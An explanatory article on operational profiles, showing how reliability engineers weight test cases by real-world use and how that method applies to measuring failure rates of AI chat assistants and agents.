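# Operational profiles: testing AI systems on inputs that represent real use

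## What an operational profile is, and why a failure rate depends on it

An operational profile describes how people use a system by listing the kinds of input it receives and the probability of each. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, which measures and predicts how often programs fail. Engineers in that field needed it because a program's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives, so any figure for that rate applies only to a particular pattern of use. Two offices can run identical copies of a program, and one may see it fail every day while the other never does, because only the first sends it the inputs it mishandles.

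Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system built on a large language model, a developer tests it and measures how often it fails. The more closely the tests resemble a particular customer's own use, the more useful that failure rate is to the customer. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes benchmark scores from reliability, two things that readers of such figures often confuse. A benchmark score summarises a system's behaviour on a fixed set of test tasks, whereas reliability is the probability that the service will do what its users require, without failure, in future use under stated conditions.

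### The terms

A demand is one complete occasion on which the system must deliver its service. For a chat assistant, a demand may be a single question or a whole conversation that settles one billing dispute. For an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with software tools, it is usually a task from instruction to finish. A demand class is a group of demands that the assessor treats as alike. Every demand must fall into exactly one class.

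The operational profile gives the probability that each class occurs in use. The test profile gives the share of each class in a set of tests. The grader (software engineers say "oracle") is the person, program or other model that decides whether each output counts as a failure. The failure rate is the probability that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated profile.

In principle, a profile could give a probability for every individual input, and *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines it that way. But any program of real size has far more possible inputs than anyone could list or try, so profiles used in practice group inputs into classes, which always hides some variation.

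A conventional program gives the same output for the same input every time. Its failures are still a matter of probability, because nobody knows exactly which inputs the next thousand users will send or which inputs the program gets wrong. Language models add a second source of chance. Most services generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed one day and fail the next.

### Musa's telephone example

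John Musa developed the idea with colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces it to a 1987 textbook he wrote with Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto, and says its original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would be realistic too. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, set out a simple procedure for working engineers. The tester specifies the inputs and their relative frequencies, selects test cases in those proportions, and keeps testing until the results support the required failure rate at the required confidence. They measured failures per hour of processor time, which suits a telephone exchange that runs continuously. For systems that answer separate requests, failures per demand is a more natural measure.

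Customers differ in what they install and in how they use it. Juhlin, also at Bell Laboratories, therefore split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (1992), so that the variety among customers could be represented by few enough test environments for a commercial project to build.

The best-known illustration is a call-forwarding service named Fone Follower, which Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be, and the service forwards their calls and faxes. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail. This is the profile:

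| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
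| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Each row is a demand class, and the testers gave fax calls 15% of the test cases because fax calls made up 15% of use. Recovery from hardware failure, in the last row, is so rare that 10,000 tests in these proportions would have only about a 1% chance of including it even once, but it matters a great deal to a telephone company. Because a profile records only how often each operation occurs, Musa also considered how much harm a failure would cause when allotting tests.

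### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose there are m demand classes. Write pᵢ for the probability that a demand belongs to class i, and qᵢ for the probability that the system fails on a demand from that class. The overall failure rate Q is then

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ = Σ pᵢqᵢ

The formula holds because every demand belongs to exactly one class, so the probabilities that a demand of class i arrives and the system fails on it add up to the overall probability of failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use the same formula for nuclear protection systems, where the classes are kinds of plant incident.

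An invented example shows how a failure rate depends on the operational profile. A company sells an AI support assistant that fails on 0.5% of account questions, 2% of refund requests, 8% of questions about technical faults and 20% of questions about injuries. One customer is an online shop whose users mostly ask about their accounts. Another is an equipment maker whose users mostly report faults. The company's own test set has an equal number of each kind of question.

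| Demand class | Failure rate | Share at the shop | Share at the equipment maker | Share in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | 0.5% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Refund requests | 2% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Technical faults | 8% | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| Injury questions | 20% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.82% | 7.1% | 7.6% |

For the shop, the sum is 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 1.82%. For the equipment maker, it is 0.10 + 0.20 + 4.80 + 2.00 = 7.1%. The assistant has the same weights and instructions in both places, but the equipment maker's failure rate is nearly four times the shop's. The test set's 7.6% is more than four times the shop's rate. It is about right for the equipment maker, but only by accident, because nobody chose equal shares with that customer in mind.

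Technical faults make up 9% of the shop's traffic but 40% of its failures. If the developer halves the failure rate on technical faults, the shop's overall failure rate falls from 1.82% to 1.46%, which its users might not notice, and the equipment maker's falls from 7.1% to 4.7%.

A change of profile can also reverse the ranking of two assistants. A second assistant, also invented, fails on 2% of account questions, 2% of refund requests, 4% of technical faults and 10% of injury questions. Its failure rate is lower than the first assistant's on the equal-share test set (4.5% against 7.6%) and at the equipment maker (4.0% against 7.1%), but higher at the shop (2.26% against 1.82%). A buyer for the shop who relied on the test set would choose the assistant that fails more often on the shop's inputs.

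Real scores can differ just as much. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine tasks in ten resemble the first set, the weighted error rate is 12.7%, and if the proportions are reversed, it is 41.2%. The evaluators assumed their mixes for illustration and did not measure anyone's use, so the scores show only how much the error rate could depend on the mix.

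The formula lets an assessor apply one customer's results to another only if the failure rate in each class stays the same. Each qᵢ is an average over all the inputs the assessor put in that class, so it can change when the mix of those inputs changes. Sclar and colleagues, whose experiments Zhao cites, changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning and saw the accuracy of one older open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differ by up to 76 percentage points. This is an extreme case from a model well behind current ones, and it doesn't measure how often real users write in the formats that did badly. But it does show that a model's failure rate can vary widely between prompts that ask the same question.

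### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is an occasion on which the system does not deliver its service. Testers often look for faults so that developers can remove them. A tester with that aim picks awkward cases, and gains little from a run in which everything passes. To estimate how often the system will fail in use, a tester needs ordinary cases in their ordinary proportions, most of which will pass. Zhao calls these two activities debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares the first to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the pupil does badly, and the second to the driving test.

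The number of faults found is a poor guide to the failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In E. N. Adams's classic 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults observed would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use (Littlewood and Strigini give some 30%, each less than once in 5,000 years). Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore fix a hundred of the rare faults without users noticing an improvement.

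Littlewood and Strigini call the probability that a fault causes a failure on a randomly chosen case the "size" of the fault. Size depends on the operational profile, so a fault that is large for the equipment maker may be tiny for the shop. Tests drawn from the profile tend to find the largest faults first. Some argued that this is an inefficient way to improve software because an expert tester would choose better cases, but experiments in the 1980s and 1990s found random selection quite efficient in some settings. Littlewood and Strigini conclude only that directed testing can find more faults and still improve reliability less. The case for drawing tests from the profile is clearer when the goal is to estimate a failure rate, because tests chosen to provoke failures don't directly measure how often the software fails in use.

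Developers sometimes know how much the failure rate in testing differs from the rate in operation. Musa and Ackerman describe a project whose testers left out repetitive cases that were unlikely to reveal anything new. This made the testing twice as severe as ordinary use, so the engineers expected half the measured failure rate in operation. They could make that correction because they knew how their tests differed from the operational profile. A developer who collects difficult prompts from many sources usually doesn't know what factor to divide by. For this reason, Zhao places benchmarks built from hard, curated tasks closer to debug testing, but accepts that a benchmark can support a reliability claim if someone justifies the link between its sampling and the intended use.

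### The conditions for statistical testing, and Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers have applied the method about as strictly as anyone. In Britain they work with IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, which recommends statistical testing, meaning tests drawn at random with the probabilities of real use. For a system that has to act only rarely, the standard attaches five assumptions, which Bishop and Povyakalo set out:

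1. The tests have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. Test runs are statistically independent of one another as regards the cause of a failure.
3. The testers have an adequate way of detecting any failure.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. None of the tests ends in failure.

The standard example is the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England. This computer-based system shuts the reactor down when readings such as temperature, pressure or neutron flux leave the safe range. Testers ran its final version through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the claim was made at 99% confidence, the level the British nuclear regulator recommends.

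If the true failure rate is q, the probability of N independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)ᴺ. The confidence bound is the highest q still compatible with the results. At 99% confidence, this is the q that makes that probability 1%. A bound of one in a thousand requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and 5,000 give a slightly lower bound of about 0.00092. This calculation assumes that the tests have the same operational profile as real use. If they don't, the bound must be calculated differently.

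Bishop and Povyakalo explain that a reactor protection system meets the five assumptions unusually well. Engineers can list the events that would trigger it, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and estimate how often each occurs. The system normally resets after a shutdown, so the software starts in the same state for every demand. The correct response to a test is obvious because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. If a test fails, the developers correct the software and restart the test count from zero.

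Even here, meeting the first assumption took work. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) warned that a computer model of the plant is good enough for statistical estimation only if it produces inputs with the frequencies of real operation, not just inputs that the plant could have produced. They had to add randomness to an existing plant model to achieve this. The regulator also did not rely on test results alone. British practice calls for evidence that the supplier followed sound processes, and separately for independent measures that build confidence in the finished system. Kuball (2024), in slides for the power company EDF Energy, lists many such measures, including code analysis, records of prior use and black-box testing, of which statistical testing is one type.

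### Where a chat assistant or an agent strains the assumptions

The fourth assumption is the only one a chat assistant meets easily, since its developer can run thousands of tests in an afternoon. Even so, 100 questions drawn from the shop's profile would include, on average, only one about an injury.

The fifth fails almost at once. With a failure rate of 1.82%, the support assistant has about a 16% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure and practically no chance of getting through 5,000. An assessor has to expect failures and estimate their proportion, with an interval around it. Zhao gives an invented rule of this kind, under which a billing assistant is accepted only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures, per conversation, is below 2.5%. Restarting from zero after each correction is also awkward when the correction is a new round of training, which can alter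 behaviour in classes unrelated to the original failure.

Grading an AI system's answers is harder than checking whether a reactor shut down. People disagree about what a good answer is, and models used as graders have known biases, such as preferring longer answers and their own. Zhao also cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which human participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Small grading errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If a grader caught every real failure of the support assistant but also marked 2% of its good answers as bad, the shop's measured rate would roughly double, from 1.8% to 3.8%, while the equipment maker's would rise only from 7.1% to 9.0%. Before grading starts, someone also has to decide whether a refusal or a transfer to a human colleague counts as a failure.

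Responses within a conversation are not independent, because an early mistake affects the user's next message and the model's next answer. Separate conversations can also share a user, a stored memory or a faulty help article, and one bad document can cause the same error in fifty answers. Zhao notes that 2,000 responses may therefore provide much less information than 2,000 independent trials. An analyst who ignores this will report too narrow an interval. Agents make the problem worse because they change the files and accounts that their later steps depend on. Treating the whole conversation or task as the demand removes part of the problem, but it makes tests fewer and more expensive.

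That leaves the first assumption, that the tests match real use. Sizewell B's engineers could work from the physics of a plant. In 1997, Littlewood and Strigini contrasted such systems with business software, whose use designers can predict only imperfectly, because having the product prompts people to do things with it that the designers never envisaged. A chat assistant is close to the extreme case, since anyone can type anything into it. A real shop would soon find that its four classes needed a fifth for everything else, and it would know least about the share and failure rate of that fifth class.

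## Building an operational profile for an AI system

An assessor who builds an operational profile makes five decisions: whose use the profile describes, what counts as one demand, how to divide the demands into classes, what share of demands each class has, and how uncertain those shares are. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the decisions aren't strictly sequential, because a later one can undo an earlier one. For example, if no log records the information needed to tell the classes apart, the assessor has to choose different classes.

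### Whose use the profile describes

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a procedure for conventional software that works down from customers to operations. The customers are the organisations that buy the system, and the users are the people who operate it. A system mode is a way of running the system that brings its own pattern of use, such as normal service or an emergency. A function is a task as the user sees it, while an operation is a task as the finished program carries it out. The engineer estimates proportions at every level. For an AI support assistant, the levels might contain the following:

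| Level | Contents for a support assistant |
|---|---|
| Customers | Companies that deploy it, such as a shop or an equipment maker |
| Users | Shoppers, repair technicians, the company's own staff |
| System modes | Answering from text alone, acting on orders through tools, running while a tool is down |
| Functions | What the user wants, such as a refund or a diagnosis |
| Operations | The same request in a given language, at a given level of expertise, after a given conversation, with or without a document |

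A language model differs most from a telephone system in the last row. The developers of a telephone system wrote its operations one by one and can list them. A language model in effect has a single operation, continuing the text it receives, so the assessor has to find the classes in the inputs.

An assessor who interviewed only human users would miss operations started by external systems or by the system itself. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide on Musa's method, lists both as possible initiators, alongside users. For an AI system, the external systems are programs that call the model through an application programming interface (API), and the system itself may start scheduled tasks.

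Littlewood and Strigini advise suppliers to put the profile in project documents that the client approves. One reason is that these documents can settle a contractual dispute if the software proves unreliable only because the client uses it differently from what the two sides agreed.

### What counts as one demand

If one demand is a whole billing dispute, the assessor must decide when the dispute ends. Zhao treats it as over when the assistant gives an adequate answer, the user is transferred to a person, the user abandons it, or it reaches a preset limit. The assessor must also specify what the assistant carries over from earlier conversations.

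Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, avoid that difficulty by assuming that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The assumption suits a benchmark better than an assistant with stored memory or an agent that works for hours in the same files, and their method excludes such uses. For those systems, the description of a demand has to include the system's state when the demand begins. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about conventional programs, whose behaviour could depend on internal variables, the computer's load or free disk space. For an agent, the equivalents are the files in its folder, its permissions and which tools are working.

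The choice of unit also changes the shares. Suppose half of all conversations are one-message questions and the other half are 20-message programming sessions. Programming makes up 50% of conversations but 95% of messages. An assessor who wants a failure rate per conversation but borrows shares from a study that counted messages would give programming almost twice its proper weight.

### Dividing demands into classes

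Many features of a demand could define its class. Zhao lists the user's intent, language and expertise, the conversation so far, the type of document involved and the conditions under which the system retrieves information. For an agent, the list should also include the state of its tools, because a request to cancel an order may succeed when the order database responds and fail when it times out.

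A feature is worth using to divide inputs into classes if the failure rate differs between those classes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) therefore want the demands within a class to be similar in difficulty, and suggest building classes from features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. In their case study, models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and returned the hazard statements listed for a substance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with more than one.

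An assessor who put all the substances in one class would report a failure rate of 33%. But in a laboratory where four-fifths of the substances had a single statement, the rate would be about 9%. Both rates are rough, because the runs covered only nine substances, and only two of those had a single statement.

Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge a practical flaw in these classes. The classes are defined by the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer, so nobody could sort a log of incoming requests into them without already knowing the answers. Sorting a real log would require a stand-in that is visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. For a support assistant, the length of an attached document or the number of products in the question might work.

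An operational profile has to record how often features occur together, because separate percentages for each feature don't show how they are correlated. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a program whose inputs are hospital patients, 45% of them male and 10% of them pregnant. A tester who multiplied the two figures would make 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men. In a support log, the people who write in Spanish may also be the ones who send photographs of broken parts, so the assessor has to count the requests that have both features.

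Making a class for every combination of attributes soon produces more classes than the data can fill. Ten intents, five languages, three levels of expertise, three types of attachment and two kinds of history make 900 classes, and a log of 500 demands would leave at least 400 of them empty. *Driving Automated Open-Architecture Testing* (Luqi, Berzins and Dailey, 2009) describes the same trade-off for US Navy weapon software, where designers need a realistic level of detail but have limited records to support it. One option it describes is to vary the width of the classes until each contains the same number of recorded cases, which gives every class equal statistical support but merges rare inputs into broad classes.

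Merging rare inputs with their neighbours is harmless if they behave alike. When there is reason to think they don't, Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping them separate. In their example, a control program works quite differently within a narrow range of temperatures. The temperature is in that range only 1% of the time, but they give the range its own probability. Injury questions to a support assistant are rare but serious, so they should also have their own probability.

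Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep large numbers of classes manageable by arranging them in levels. They divide domains such as law and coding into subdomains, which for coding could be Python and C++. If coding makes up 20% of use and Python makes up 60% of coding, Python makes up 12% of all use. The levels also let an assessor take the broad shares from one source and the finer ones from another. The researchers don't prescribe a taxonomy, because the right one depends on the application.

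### Where the shares come from

CSIAC (2013), an information centre of the US Department of Defense, describes two main ways to derive a profile for testing. Engineers can record the operation of a previous or similar system, or start from the planned functions and estimate how often each will occur. Assessors of AI systems have a few more sources, each of which omits some users.

A released product's own logs are the closest record of its real use. But they usually leave out people who opted out of data collection, conversations that users deleted, and business customers whose contracts stop the provider from keeping or reading their data. A model developer can therefore know much more about its consumer chat users than about its API traffic. Zhao adds that the records may contain few examples of important kinds of task and that user feedback is selective. Logs also under-represent tasks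 that the product does badly, because people stop using it for them.

Before release, the nearest substitute is the log of an earlier version. It has the same gaps, and it also lacks requests from the users the new version will attract and most requests for features the old one didn't have. If a developer gives the assistant the power to issue refunds, the old log will contain many requests for information on how to get a refund but few for the assistant to issue one.

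People without access to a company's logs often use public collections of conversations. For *WildChat*, Wenting Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models if they agreed to have their conversations collected and published. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers.

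Neither collection represents people who would refuse to have their conversations published, which probably includes most people with a confidential contract or a medical worry. Both also lack business traffic through APIs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come partly to test models, so they ask more trick questions than someone with a job to finish. Both collections began with the models of 2023, before people routinely gave long tasks to agents. Zhao regards any public dataset as a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to the intended use. An assessor can still take realistic wording from these collections, even when their proportions of different requests are wrong for the product.

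A new kind of product has no usage log, so its developers must guess how people will use it. People who know the business can often predict which requests will be common, but they leave out uses that nobody planned. Tunctürk and colleagues, who had no usage log for their chemistry system, assumed that 20% of substances would have one hazard statement and 80% would have more. Such an assumption is legitimate if the assessor labels it as one. A short trial with real users provides a better estimate, and CSIAC recommends holding it at a site whose use is representative of the main environment.

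### What two usage studies found

Model developers also publish summaries of how people use their products. These cover far more users than the public collections, but outsiders see only the totals. Two studies from the summer of 2025 show how much the totals depend on the product and on the method of counting.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models classified the messages so that no researcher had to read private text. The models read each message with up to ten messages before it. The sample came from consumer accounts and excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, API traffic, deleted conversations, people who had opted out of model training, and users who gave their age as under 18. By mid-2025, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of messages,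 and seeking information and writing for about 24% each. Computer programming made up only about 4% of messages over the whole sample.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries, names the groups and, to protect users' privacy, discards any that are too small. For the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, Appel, McCrory and colleagues sampled a million conversations from one week in August on the free and Pro plans of the Claude app, and a million API records. Their classifier matched each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the app conversations and 44% of the API traffic. The app sample had no business accounts, and the API sample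 left out customers who reach the models through other companies' cloud services. These shares describe only August 2025, and Anthropic has published newer editions since.

The gap between 4% and 36% is partly due to how the two studies measured use. "Computer and mathematical tasks" is a wider category than programming, and OpenAI's team counted messages while Anthropic's counted conversations. But the two products also attract different people, and there is no reason to think a third product would resemble either. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call OpenAI's study the most comprehensive data on how groups of users use ChatGPT, which supports using it to profile ChatGPT but not other products.

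Even for the same product, these categories are a poor substitute for demand classes. They sort conversations by subject, so "writing" can include both a birthday message and a legal brief. Anthropic's privacy rule also removes the smallest groups, where an assessor would look for rare and dangerous requests. The published shares are most useful for the top level of a profile, and the product's own records can supply the detail below it.

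### How uncertain the shares are

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three reasons why tests depart from real use: the assessor is wrong about how the system is used, the written profile simplifies that use, and a finite set of tests only approximates the proportions in the profile. The assessor's errors arise partly because the log omits some users, and a longer log of the same people doesn't correct this. They also arise by chance, because a log is only a sample of use.

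The effect of chance is easiest to see in a class that hasn't appeared at all. Dividing the number of cases by the size of the log gives a share of zero, which is far too confident if the log is short. Tunctürk and colleagues use a formula from the imprecise Dirichlet model, a method that replaces a single starting assumption about the shares with a whole set of them. Suppose the log has M demands, of which mₖ belong to class k. The model in effect adds s imaginary demands whose classes nobody knows. If none of them belongs to class k, the expected share is at its lowest, and if all of them do, it is at its highest:

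mₖ / (M + s) ≤ expected share of class k ≤ (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

The assessor chooses s, usually 1 or 2. If s = 2 and none of 500 logged demands belong to the class, the expected share lies between 0 and 2/502 (about 0.4%). The upper limit is a reasonable warning, since a class with a true share of 0.4% would be missing from about one in seven logs of 500 demands.

This range covers the expected share under different starting assumptions. It is not a confidence interval, and the true share can lie outside it. For the class with no cases in 500 independent demands, an ordinary 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.6%. The difference is much larger for common classes. If 100 of the 500 demands belong to a class, the formula gives a range of 19.9% to 20.3%, while an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%. Reporting only the narrower range would leave out most of the sampling error.

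Both calculations assume that the classifier sorted the log correctly. Suppose that 1% of demands are injury questions, and that the classifier correctly labels nine in ten of them but also labels 2% of all other demands as injury questions. The measured share will then be about 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. More data won't fix this, so someone has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

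Uncertainty about the profile matters more when failure rates differ more between classes. Tunctürk and colleagues examined this effect in a version of their system in which three models vote on the answer. With the share of single-statement substances fixed at 20%, their range for the system's failure rate was 2.6 percentage points wide. Allowing that share to lie anywhere from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points. Most of the width came from limited testing of the models, so more tests would have narrowed the range more than a better profile. In a system with one very unreliable class, a better profile could easily help more than extra tests.

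### Kinds of use that nobody has recorded

The Dirichlet formula applies to classes that the assessor has already named. For kinds of use that nobody has thought of, there is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The assessor sorts the M logged demands into fine-grained kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are f₁ of these, the estimated share of future demands that will be of a kind not yet seen is

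f₁ / M

If someone removed one demand from the log at random, the chance that no other demand in the log was of the same kind would be exactly f₁/M. The next demand to arrive relates to the log in nearly the same way, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about f₁/M.

Suppose that 15 kinds of request occur once each in a log of 500 requests. The estimated share of unfamiliar requests is then 3%. If the assistant failed on all of them, they alone would cause a failure rate of 3%, which is higher than the shop's 1.82% in the earlier example. The assessor can't tell from the estimate whether the assistant would fail on them.

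The estimate also depends on how finely the assessor sorts demands into classes. With four broad classes, no class will occur just once in a log of 500, so the estimate will be zero and meaningless. A single user who sends the same odd request five times can make that request look familiar, so taking one demand from each user is safer. The estimate covers only new requests from the kind of people already in the log, not requests from business customers whose traffic the developer has never seen.

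### One profile or several

A supplier with many customers can average their profiles or keep them separate. Littlewood and Strigini say the choice depends on the decision the supplier is making. If every failure costs the supplier a known amount, an average profile is enough to predict the total cost. The average is useless for a safety system in a dangerous plant that needs its own licence. For a new customer the supplier knows nothing about, the average profile gives a best guess, and the worst existing customer's profile gives a more cautious one. Often the supplier needs both, to check that the average is acceptable and that no single customer fares much worse.

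CSIAC likewise notes that different market segments may need different profiles, and suggests a separate one for operations whose failure would be catastrophic. Groups of users within one customer may also need separate profiles. If an assistant fails on 20% of demands from the 5% of users who write in a particular language, and on 2% of everyone else's, its overall failure rate is 2.9%. Reporting only the overall rate would hide how poorly the assistant serves that 5%.

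A separate profile for each group requires data from that group, and small groups provide little. Zhao suggests partial pooling, which combines a small group's data with data from the whole population. Suppose technical faults make up 9% of all demands but 30% of one group's logged demands (6 of 20). If the analyst gives the overall share the weight of 80 demands, the group's estimate becomes (6 + 80 × 0.09) / (20 + 80), or 13.2%. With the same weight, a group with 600 technical faults among 2,000 demands would have an estimate of 29.2%, close to its own figure of 30%. The weight of 80 is arbitrary here, whereas a full statistical model would estimate it from how much the groups differ.

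Pooling keeps the analyst from reading too much into 20 demands, but it also makes a genuinely unusual small group look more ordinary than it is. When the data can't determine the profile, Zhao proposes that the assessor state a range of plausible ones. For the group with 20 demands, that range might run from 9% to 30% technical faults, and the assessor could then check whether the decision to release the assistant changes between those two values.

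## Checking whether an existing test set matches real use

Most assessors have tests before they have an operational profile. Public benchmarks exist for many subjects, and developers keep test sets from earlier releases. Before estimating a failure rate from any of them, an assessor needs to know whether each demand class makes up the same share of the test set as it does of real use, and whether the tests within each class resemble real demands.

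### Why test prompts differ from real ones

Most of the differences between test sets and real use come from sensible choices. Questions that every model answers correctly don't help rank models, so benchmark writers prefer hard ones. Safety testers want prompts that provoke a failure. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts, chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial.

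Even real prompts become unrepresentative when someone selects them because models handled them badly. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set consists of production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of its prompts about hate, but in production traffic the graders found hateful output in only 39 of every 100,000 replies, a rate almost 150 times lower, because most users ask about other things. Comparing models on such a set can also be misleading. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts, while in production it fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

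Ease of grading also influences which questions a test set includes. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but a request to redraft a letter to a landlord has no single correct answer. Practical limits on running the test can also shape the selection. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. To suit the filters and rate limits of commercial APIs, its makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords and kept 300 in each of seven categories. The categories are therefore equal in size because that was convenient to run, and the most sensitive questions are missing.

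A test set may rely on single-turn prompts in tidy English because they are easy to write and run, but real users make typing errors, switch languages and refer to something they wrote ten messages earlier. Test sets also become less useful over time, because users take up new tasks, products gain features, and published questions can end up in a model's training data.

| Choice | What it is good for | Likely effect on the measured failure rate |
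|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | Ranking strong models, which would all pass easy ones | Too high |
| Prompts that made an earlier model fail | Finding faults and checking repairs | Too high |
| Answers that a program can mark | Cheap, consistent grading | Unknown, because open-ended requests are missing |
| Short, single-turn prompts | Running many tests that don't affect one another | Too low if failures build up over a conversation |
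| Clean English | Comparing models without differences in wording | Too low if users' own wording causes failures |
| The same questions every year | Following progress over time | Too low if models have trained on the answers |

Differences between a benchmark and real use can make the benchmark's failure rate higher or lower than the failure rate in real use, so an assessor can't treat the benchmark's rate as a safe upper limit just because its questions are hard.

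### Comparing class shares

The most direct check is to sort the tests and a sample of real inputs into the same demand classes, using the same classifier, and compare the shares. If pᵢ is the share of class i in use and tᵢ its share in the test set, a common measure of the difference is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − tᵢ|

For the online shop in the earlier example, the four differences are 35, 5, 16 and 24 percentage points, so D is 40%. This means 40% of the tests would have to move to a different class for the shares to match. D limits the error in the overall failure rate only if the failure rate within each class is the same in the tests as in use.

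*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 6,070 real questions about the climate with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. The real questions came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ClimateQ&A, a specialised assistant that the French public had used. A language model gave each question up to three labels each for its topic, the user's intent and the expected form of answer. When a question had three topics, the first counted for a half, the second for a third and the last for a sixth.

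The benchmark was far narrower than real use on all three:

- **Topic.** The share of atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark. Climate policy and the energy transition, which users often asked about, were almost absent.
- **Intent.** Looking up a fact accounted for as much as 60% of the benchmark, about 40 points more than in real use. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing.
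- **Form.** The benchmark mostly called for a short value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, while users wanted paragraphs and lists. The largest gap for any form was 37 points.

Liu and colleagues then looked only at questions about atmospheric science, and the gaps in intent and form remained. An assessor who corrected only the topics would still be testing fact lookup, even though the users want advice.

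The three sources of real questions had very similar mixes of topics, so the result is less likely to depend on one unusual group of users. But the study covers one family of benchmark questions, all at graduate level, and a climate research group might find those closer to its own use than the questions in WildChat. The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation, and most of the questions were in English. They didn't measure failure rates, so the size of the error caused by the mismatch is unknown.

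A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the mix of questions in it. A poetry benchmark may contain no haiku, as Diddee, Yauney and colleagues note in *BenchBrowser* (2026). Their search tool takes a description of an intended use and retrieves the relevant questions from more than 20 benchmark suites, so a buyer can read what a benchmark tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) warns that a model may score differently in two languages because the two test sets contain different mixes of subjects. Among benchmarks for agents, *TerminalWorld* (2026), made from recordings of people working at a command line, includes common jobs such as managing cloud servers that are severely under-represented in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set written by experts.

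Comparing each class's share of the test set with its share of real use shows the assessor which tests to add or remove, but it misses differences within a class. For example, a test set could have the right share of refund requests but include only polite, one-sentence ones, even if real requests vary more.

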